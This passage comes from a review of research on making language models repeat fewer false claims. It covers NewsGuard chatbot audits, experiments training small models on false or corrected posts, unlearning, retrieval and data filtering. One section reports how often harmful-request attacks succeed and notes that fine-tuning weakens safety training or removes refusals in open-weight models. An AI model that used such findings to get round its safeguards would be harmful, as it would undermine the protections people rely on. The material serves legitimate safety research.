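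The two kinds of text also differed in length, as the excerpts were 80 to 120 words long and the fact-checked claims were single sentences. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that length alone can't explain the difference, because Claude treated both kinds of text almost alike. That shows only that length had little effect on Claude, and it could still have affected DeepSeek. The models may also have been trained on the fact-checked claims, which come from a well-known public dataset.

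A bigger problem for testing oversampling is that a model could rewrite a text on request without affirming its claims, even if it knew they were false. GPT-4o and Claude identified the traits about equally well, but GPT-4o refused 6% of the excerpts and Claude 44%, so recognising the reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee refusal. The labels describe the reasoning in a text rather than whether its conclusion is false, and one of the topics, the laboratory origin of COVID-19, is still an open question. The excerpts would be more useful as openings for a test in which the model has to say whether the claims are true.

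### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard has audited leading chatbots since July 2024, monthly at first and later quarterly. It gives each chatbot 30 prompts, three for each of ten current false claims. The three prompts imitate a neutral user, a user who assumes the claim is true, and a user trying to produce misinformation.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Two other editions, from IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor* and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), make that trend look much less certain. The last column leaves out the non-answers:

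| Edition | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Rejected the claim | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (first) | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The rate of false claims nearly doubled between the two Augusts but fell by a third between the two Julys. If non-answers count as failures, the August failure rate also fell, from 49% to 35%.

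Each edition uses only ten claims, and they change every time. If the 300 answers in each August audit were independent, the 17-point rise would have a margin of error of about 7 points. If answers about the same claim had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be about 22 points, and the choice of claims could explain the rise.

The latest overall figure is from January 2026, when eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in an audit by NewsGuard (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). NewsGuard's public summary of its May audit gives no overall rate. In July, NewsGuard and NPR tested six chatbots using only neutral and leading questions, and the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time.

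NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because high failure rates help it sell its services to AI companies. It sells them testing, which it advertises as reducing failures by two-thirds or more, and licenses its database of false claims to them. This interest is a good reason for outsiders to check the choice of claims and the scoring, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its leading and malicious prompts as reflecting how people really use chatbots, and says it has given researchers prompts on request.

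### Why product audits can't credit training data

An audit of a finished product measures the model together with its search tool, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its post-training, so a change in any of these can change the answers. Between the 2024 and 2025 audits, for example, developers gave chatbots web access and had them decline fewer questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

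Answers can change within days. In October 2026, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate in Texas when NewsGuard asked about it. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, AFP tried again and found the tools citing the fact-checks. Google and Microsoft attributed the change to the availability of newer reporting. An auditor who tested only at those two times would have recorded an improvement that had nothing to do with training. Fact-checks don't always have this effect. Full Fact (2026) reports that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about those claims.

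Developers can also fix how a system responds to the specific questions in an audit. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them.

The way testers access a model is also open to dispute. In the midterm study, the researchers collected some of Claude's answers through its programming interface, and Anthropic told NPR that some safeguards might not have been active there. The researchers replied that they had compared those answers with answers from the website and found similar results.

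NPR reports research suggesting that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data, but a chatbot with web access can find the same fact-checks online. To measure the effect of training alone, developers have to turn search off and compare models trained with and without the extra truthful text, using the same system prompt and post-training for both. They should test both models before post-training to see whether the extra text had any effect, and again afterwards to see whether the effect lasted.

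## What happened when models were trained on truthful or corrected text

Levy and colleagues proposed oversampling truthful text in 2021, but no published study appears to have tested it directly on conspiracy theories. A direct test would add truthful text about the theories to a model's training data, leave the false text in place, and compare how often the model and a matched control affirm the theories. The evidence for the method still comes from experiments that each lack some part of this test.

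Tian and Rizoiu came closest to testing the oversampling of truthful text. They trained models on real misinformation from Facebook, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text, but the corrections replaced the false posts rather than being added to them. Churina and colleagues did mix true and false text, but only about simple facts that few people dispute. Raza and colleagues used claims that fact-checkers had rejected, and *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Fore, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used false claims about climate change, but neither study had a matched control. Studies of Wikipedia text, curated answers on sensitive topics, and harmful requests are even less direct tests, because they did not measure whether a model affirms popular falsehoods.

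### Corrected posts about the Australian bushfires

In January 2020, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that summer's bushfires. In fact, the police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of offences, and some of those people had received only a caution. The police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires.

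Tian and Rizoiu continued the pretraining of a small model on 256,000 tokens. One version of this text included 100 passages from the false posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. Another version had corrected posts in the same positions, and a third had neutral text there. They trained three models on each version, with different random seeds. (The main text of their paper calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix specifies Qwen2.5-1.5B.)

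They then gave each model twelve prompts asking for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires. No prompt contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson. In a separate test, they asked each model how many people the police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true number exceeds neither, so an answer above either threshold was wrong on that check.

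| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

Models trained on the corrected posts asserted arson arrests far less often than models trained on the false ones. This is good evidence that the false posts caused the assertions, but a developer who oversamples truthful text doesn't take the false text out. The comparison between corrected and neutral text is more relevant, and there the experiment had almost no room to show a benefit. The models asserted arson arrests in only 1 of 36 answers after neutral text, and the original model never did. Even a perfect correction could only have reduced 1 to 0, which no test of this size could distinguish from chance.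 (The increase from 1 to 3 could easily be chance too.)

To show that truthful text suppresses a falsehood, researchers have to start with a model that affirms it. They could train two versions on the same 100 false passages, adding corrections to one and neutral text to the other. Adding 1,900 corrections would reduce the false share to 5%. If the corrections averaged 45 tokens, as the false passages do, they would total 85,500 tokens, a third of the training text. The experiment would take little compute because the run is so short.

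The third column of the table is less encouraging. Models trained on the corrected posts often wrote correctly about charges instead of arrests but gave the wrong number, 14. Models trained on neutral text seldom stated a wrong number. Truthful text can evidently lead a model to state details it has not learned properly, much as Newman and colleagues suspected when they fine-tuned models on unfamiliar biographies.

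Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number and the wording separately, with twelve answers for each combination. When the passages described arrests for arson, that claim appeared in 58% of answers if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% if they gave 183. When the passages described charges over allegedly deliberate fires, the claim of arrests appeared in no answers, whichever number the passages gave. Correcting only the inflated number would therefore leave the main falsehood in place. Even when the passages had the right number and wording, only 1 of the 12 answers gave the full account.

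The models trained on neutral text got 68 of the 96 decisions wrong, which left room for improvement. They often answered 133, a number they had not learned from the posts. Training on the corrected posts reduced the errors to 48, so truthful text beat neutral text in a matched comparison. But no model in any group gave the correct number by the end of training. An answer of 14 would have passed both thresholds, and the 96 decisions come from only 48 answers. The result also concerns a poorly remembered statistic, which is different from a belief in a conspiracy.

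During training on the false posts, the models' use of the exact false figure, 183, fell from 22 of 48 answers to 3, but their wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 because many of them had switched to 133. A developer who searched the output for 183 would have thought the problem was nearly gone.

### Correcting a falsehood the model has already learned

A popular misconception is usually in a model's training data long before anyone writes a correction for that model. Tian and Rizoiu imitated this situation by training two small Qwen2.5 models on 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries and adding false statements about 11 of those capitals.

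With 500 false statements per country, 52% of the statements about its capital were false, and each model gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 false statements, 68% were false, and the false capital had the higher probability in all 33. Because this measure only compares two answers, a modest majority of false text may be enough to make the false capital more probable in every case. The results still support the view that it matters a good deal whether more than half of the text is true, because the amount of true text stayed the same and the outcome changed as false text overtook it.

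The researchers then tried two remedies of equal length on the larger model after it had trained on 1,000 false statements per country. Further training on geography that left out the affected countries made things worse. The models began their answers with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true statements worked much better, and the models then preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons. So leaving a falsehood out of later training data will probably not remove it from a model that has learned it.

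#### Whether the models could use the corrected fact

Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game. A program lays out eight city cards and gives the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital is among four of the cards. The program then picks the card that best fits the answers. Its rule for picking never changes, so any change in its picks must come from the model.

Training on the falsehood affected these picks much less than it affected direct answers, so direct questions overstated its wider effect. Across eight models, the false capital won 95.8–100% of direct comparisons, but the share of games in which the program picked it rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

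Direct questions could also make a correction look more complete than it was. In models trained on both true and false statements, correction left most decisions intact, with game accuracy going from 88.8% to 82.7%. In a separate experiment, where false statements had replaced every true one, correction again restored the preference for the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons. But game accuracy fell to 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from picking a card at random. Models that had never trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction.

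The models scored low because their answers to the yes-or-no questions became almost random, not because they still favored the false capital. The program picked that capital in only 25 of 825 games, and the same models had scored between 81% and 94% before the correction. Tian and Rizoiu do not explain why earlier training on falsehoods would make a model so fragile. They also could not confirm the result with Llama models, which lost accuracy in the game after correction even if they had never been trained on falsehoods, so the extra training itself could have been responsible.

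Most conspiracy theories appear in training data alongside accurate text, so the experiment that kept the true statements is the better guide to oversampling. After correction, its models gave the right answer, but the falsehood was easier to bring back than in models that received the correction without the false training. The true capital led the false one by a median log-probability margin of about 5, compared with 13 to 17 in the other models. When the prompt told the models to use the false capital, the program picked it in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the other models.

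### Wikipedia text and small curated sets

Two early studies tested whether models improve when trained on better-than-average text. Neither study targeted a list of falsehoods, but developers might be tempted to use such text instead of writing corrections.

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, continued the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia alone. They had it complete thousands of true and false opening sentences, and then checked whether the names, places and dates in each continuation appeared in the relevant Wikipedia article. These are the results for the true openings:

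| Model | Named items not in the article | Continuations that Wikipedia supported |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| Further training on Wikipedia | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, with the article's title before each sentence | 34.4% | 4.2% |
| The same, learning only from the second half of each sentence | 31.6% | 7.6% |

Plain Wikipedia text made no difference. One likely reason is that the original training data already included Wikipedia, so the model was mostly training on articles it had already seen. Lee and colleagues also point to the way training software cuts documents into pieces. The model can't learn anything about Barack Obama from a sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois" if his name is in a different piece. Putting the article's title in front of every sentence solved this. With both changes, the largest version of the model, which has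 530 billion parameters, improved similarly, from 33.3% to 18.3%.

The first column may overstate the improvement. The measure counts every outside name as an error, even when the sentence is true, and a model that has learned to stick to one subject will mention fewer such names. The share of continuations that Wikipedia supported rose much less. When Lee and colleagues read through errors from the largest model, they singled out two kinds: mixed-up names, such as attributing a novel to the wrong author, and made-up facts. Neither is a popular misconception, so the study gives no evidence on whether Wikipedia text would displace one.

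The practical lesson that each passage should name its subject and make sense on its own has held up. Later researchers, including Slocum and colleagues in 2025, went further by restating facts in many different documents. Plain Wikipedia text can also help. In experiments by Newman and colleagues, it made the biographies Mistral wrote more accurate.

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on only 80 questions with professionally written answers. They first chose eight sensitive categories, including health, injustice and political opinion, and wrote down the position a model should take on each. On health, for instance, it should oppose unconventional medicine as a scientific alternative to treatment. Only 10 of the questions concerned areas where GPT-3 had done badly, and the other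 70 covered broad subjects such as history and science.

The researchers also trained a control model on 100 extracts of similar length from books and Wikipedia, to separate the effect of the chosen content from the effect of good writing. Raters who did not know which model had written each answer gave the highest scores to the model trained on the 80 curated answers. On an automated measure of toxicity, the control model scored somewhat better than the original, and the model trained on the curated answers scored better still.

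The effect was greatest in the largest models. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the 80 used for training. The result therefore fits the later finding by Joshi and colleagues that training on a small set of true answers can change how a model responds to unrelated misconceptions. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the curated answers drew out behavior GPT-3 had already learned from similar text in pretraining.

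But the control differed from the curated set in format as well as content. The curated set and the test both consisted of questions and answers, while the control consisted of extracts from longer works, so some of the advantage could have come from practice at answering questions. The raters also judged whether an answer fitted a chosen position, which an inaccurate answer can do.

Fine-tuning on chosen answers has since become a routine part of post-training. It has also become clearer how easily further training can undo its effects, which is a good reason to study text added earlier in training.

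### Text added to reduce harmful output

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make models less willing to help with harmful requests by changing the pretraining data. In their models of 1.7 billion parameters, the rate of successful attacks, meaning harmful requests that the model went along with, fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. They combined several methods, so this headline result doesn't measure the effect of added text alone.

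The researchers also reported results as they introduced the methods one by one. They measured attacks after each model had received ordinary safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the effect of safety training.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of unsafe text | 33.6% |
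| With refusals of harmful requests as well | 25.1% |
| With articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| With tags marking unsafe passages | about 8% |

The rewritten text is the component most like oversampling. A language model rewrote web pages with moderately unsafe content as lessons, podcasts or conversations that kept the facts and explained the context. In one example, a caption about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Adding this material lowered the success rate of attacks by about 10 points compared with the safest text alone, and by 5 points compared with unfiltered text.

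Refusals produced a further drop of 8.5 points, and the explanatory articles a drop of 5.1. Maini and colleagues describe the articles as bringing the largest gain, but by these numbers the articles brought the smallest of the three. Their effect might have been larger if they had been introduced first. Together, the three kinds of added text account for a fall from 43.8% to 20.0%.

The last step uses a different method. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token into unsafe passages so that the model would learn to recognize them, and designed a way of generating text that avoids continuations likely to produce that token. Some of the fall from 20% to about 8% may therefore come from how the model generates text rather than what it learned.

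The effect of text added in pretraining seemed to last. After safety training, models with and without the added text both resisted nearly all attacks. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, the attack success rate nearly quadrupled for the standard model but rose only slightly for the model with the added text. Similarly, models trained with the unsafe-content tag only in fine-tuning ended with an attack success rate of around 30%, compared with about 8% for those trained with it in pretraining.

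This supports adding text early, but the added text, like Tice and colleagues' examples of well-behaved AI, taught a general habit rather than particular facts. *Safety Pretraining* also doesn't establish that accuracy mattered, because it had no control with equally careful text that contained no safety lesson.

### Unlearning, fine-tuning and retrieval

Besides training on more truthful text, developers can try other ways to correct a falsehood in a finished model. Fore and colleagues compared several of these on climate change. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on false claims until it gave answers such as "Global warming is a hoax", and then tried to repair it.

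One method fine-tuned the model on true answers. Another, retrieval, left the model unchanged but gave it relevant true answers with each question. A third, unlearning, trained the model to make chosen text less probable. The version of unlearning that worked best, called gradient difference, lowers the probability of the false answers while also training on other text to preserve what the model should keep.

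GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers with known true claims and known false ones:

| Model | Agreed with the true claim | Contradicted the true claim | Agreed with the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 59.7% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| After training on false claims | 31.4% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| Repaired by retrieval | 59.4% | 22.7% | 26.4% |
| Repaired by fine-tuning on true answers | 59.2% | 17.6% | 22.3% |
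| Repaired by unlearning | 41.1% | 11.2% | 16.9% |

(The first two columns cover questions based on true claims, and the last covers questions based on false ones.)

Unlearning reduced harmful answers more than fine-tuning on true answers did, as Fore and colleagues conclude, but the unlearned model also gave many fewer correct answers. Of the answers that either agreed with or contradicted a true claim, 21% were contradictions after unlearning and 23% after fine-tuning on true answers. Most of unlearning's advantage on those questions therefore came from answers that neither agreed with nor contradicted the claim. Whether that is better overall depends on the subject. A vague answer about a vaccine is better than a false one, but it doesn't give the person asking the information they wanted.

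None of the methods fully restored the original model. A simpler form of unlearning, which only made the false answers less likely, cut agreement with the false claims from 37.8% to 26.4%. But the model then agreed with only 24.2% of the true claims and contradicted 44.9% of them, both worse than before the repair.

Unlearning had an important advantage in this experiment because the researchers could reverse the training with the same false claims they had just trained the model on. A developer trying to remove a real conspiracy theory would have to find its many wordings across trillions of tokens, in a model that had absorbed it over months. Making the model less likely to produce a few hundred examples might not work as well in that case. Truthful text also has to cover many wordings, but its writers need to know only what is true and which questions people ask.

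The study had no control model fine-tuned on unrelated true answers, so further training on any sensible text might have produced some of the recovery seen after fine-tuning. Tian and Rizoiu's replay experiments make that less likely for firmly learned facts, because training on unrelated text did not displace the false capitals their models had learned.

#### Putting the correction in the prompt

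Retrieval produced correct answers about as well as fine-tuning did, even though it left the model unchanged and drew on only a small collection of answers. Tian and Rizoiu saw a similar effect in the bushfire models. When they put the correct distinction between charges and other legal action in the prompt, the models trained on false posts no longer asserted arson arrests in any of their 12 answers, though three answers still gave a wrong number of charges. In a small test of the capitals game, one corrected model got 43 of 55 games right without help, 55 when the prompt stated the true capital, and 44 when it stated an irrelevant fact.

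So a model that has learned a falsehood can often still use the truth when someone supplies it. This makes retrieval the sensible choice for new rumours, facts that change and finished models that a developer can't retrain. But retrieval depends on what the search returns, and in a data void that may be the false page. It also doesn't help when the model runs without search, or when nobody realises that a request needs checking. For example, a request for a film script about the Moon landing is unlikely to trigger a search on why the flag moved.

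### When removing text works better than adding it

Removing false text reduces $F$ in the formula for the false share, while oversampling increases $wT$. In the example with 6,000 false passages and 4,000 truthful ones, a filter that removed 5,000 of the false passages would cut the false share from 60% to 20% without any new text. Reaching 5% would then take 19,000 truthful exposures instead of 114,000, which lowers the weight needed on the existing truthful passages from 28.5 to 4.75. Developers could reach a weight of 4.75 mostly by repeating the text they have, whereas 28.5 would require far more repetitions than seem useful.

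Combining the two methods therefore requires a much lower weight on truthful passages than oversampling alone, provided that the filter is accurate. A crude filter will remove some fact-checks and rebuttals, because they contain many of the same words as the claims they reject. If the filter in this example also discarded 1,000 truthful passages, the false share would be 25% and the remaining truthful passages would need a weight of 6.3, which is still a large improvement. A filter that removed true and false passages at the same rate would achieve nothing, because the ratio between them would not change.

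Removal works best when the false text comes from sources that a developer can identify and that contain little else of value, such as the Pravda sites. It is also better when the information itself is dangerous. Instructions for making a weapon can be accurate, so truthful text would not correct them, and more text on the subject could make matters worse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering in models with public weights. Anyone can fine-tune such a model until it stops refusing, but that does not supply knowledge that was never in its training data.

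The same reasoning doesn't apply to conspiracy theories, because users will keep asking about ideas like the flat Earth whether or not the training data mentions them. Levy and colleagues argued that a model needs some knowledge of a conspiracy theory to recognise it. Results from Maini and colleagues support this, as training on only the safest text made their models slightly easier to attack. They believe that a model with no exposure to unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. However, one result from small models is not enough to settle this, and Tice and colleagues found that filtering out discussion of AI reduced harmful choices, though adding good examples reduced them more.

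Removing false text from a data void may leave too little for a model to learn from. If a developer deletes the 60 passages that affirm the rumour about a laboratory, only the 20 corrections remain, which is probably too few. The model would then have to guess when asked about the laboratory. Adding a thousand accurate passages would deal with both the rumour and the guessing.

Removing text from the training data doesn't help a finished model unless the developer retrains it. Further training on clean data left the false capitals in place, so the realistic choices are training on true text, unlearning and retrieval. Training on true text works well with retrieval because the model can answer common questions from what it has learned and look up the rest. Unlearning might be worth adding for a few harmful statements that the model repeats almost word for word, as long as someone checks that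 the model still answers related questions correctly.
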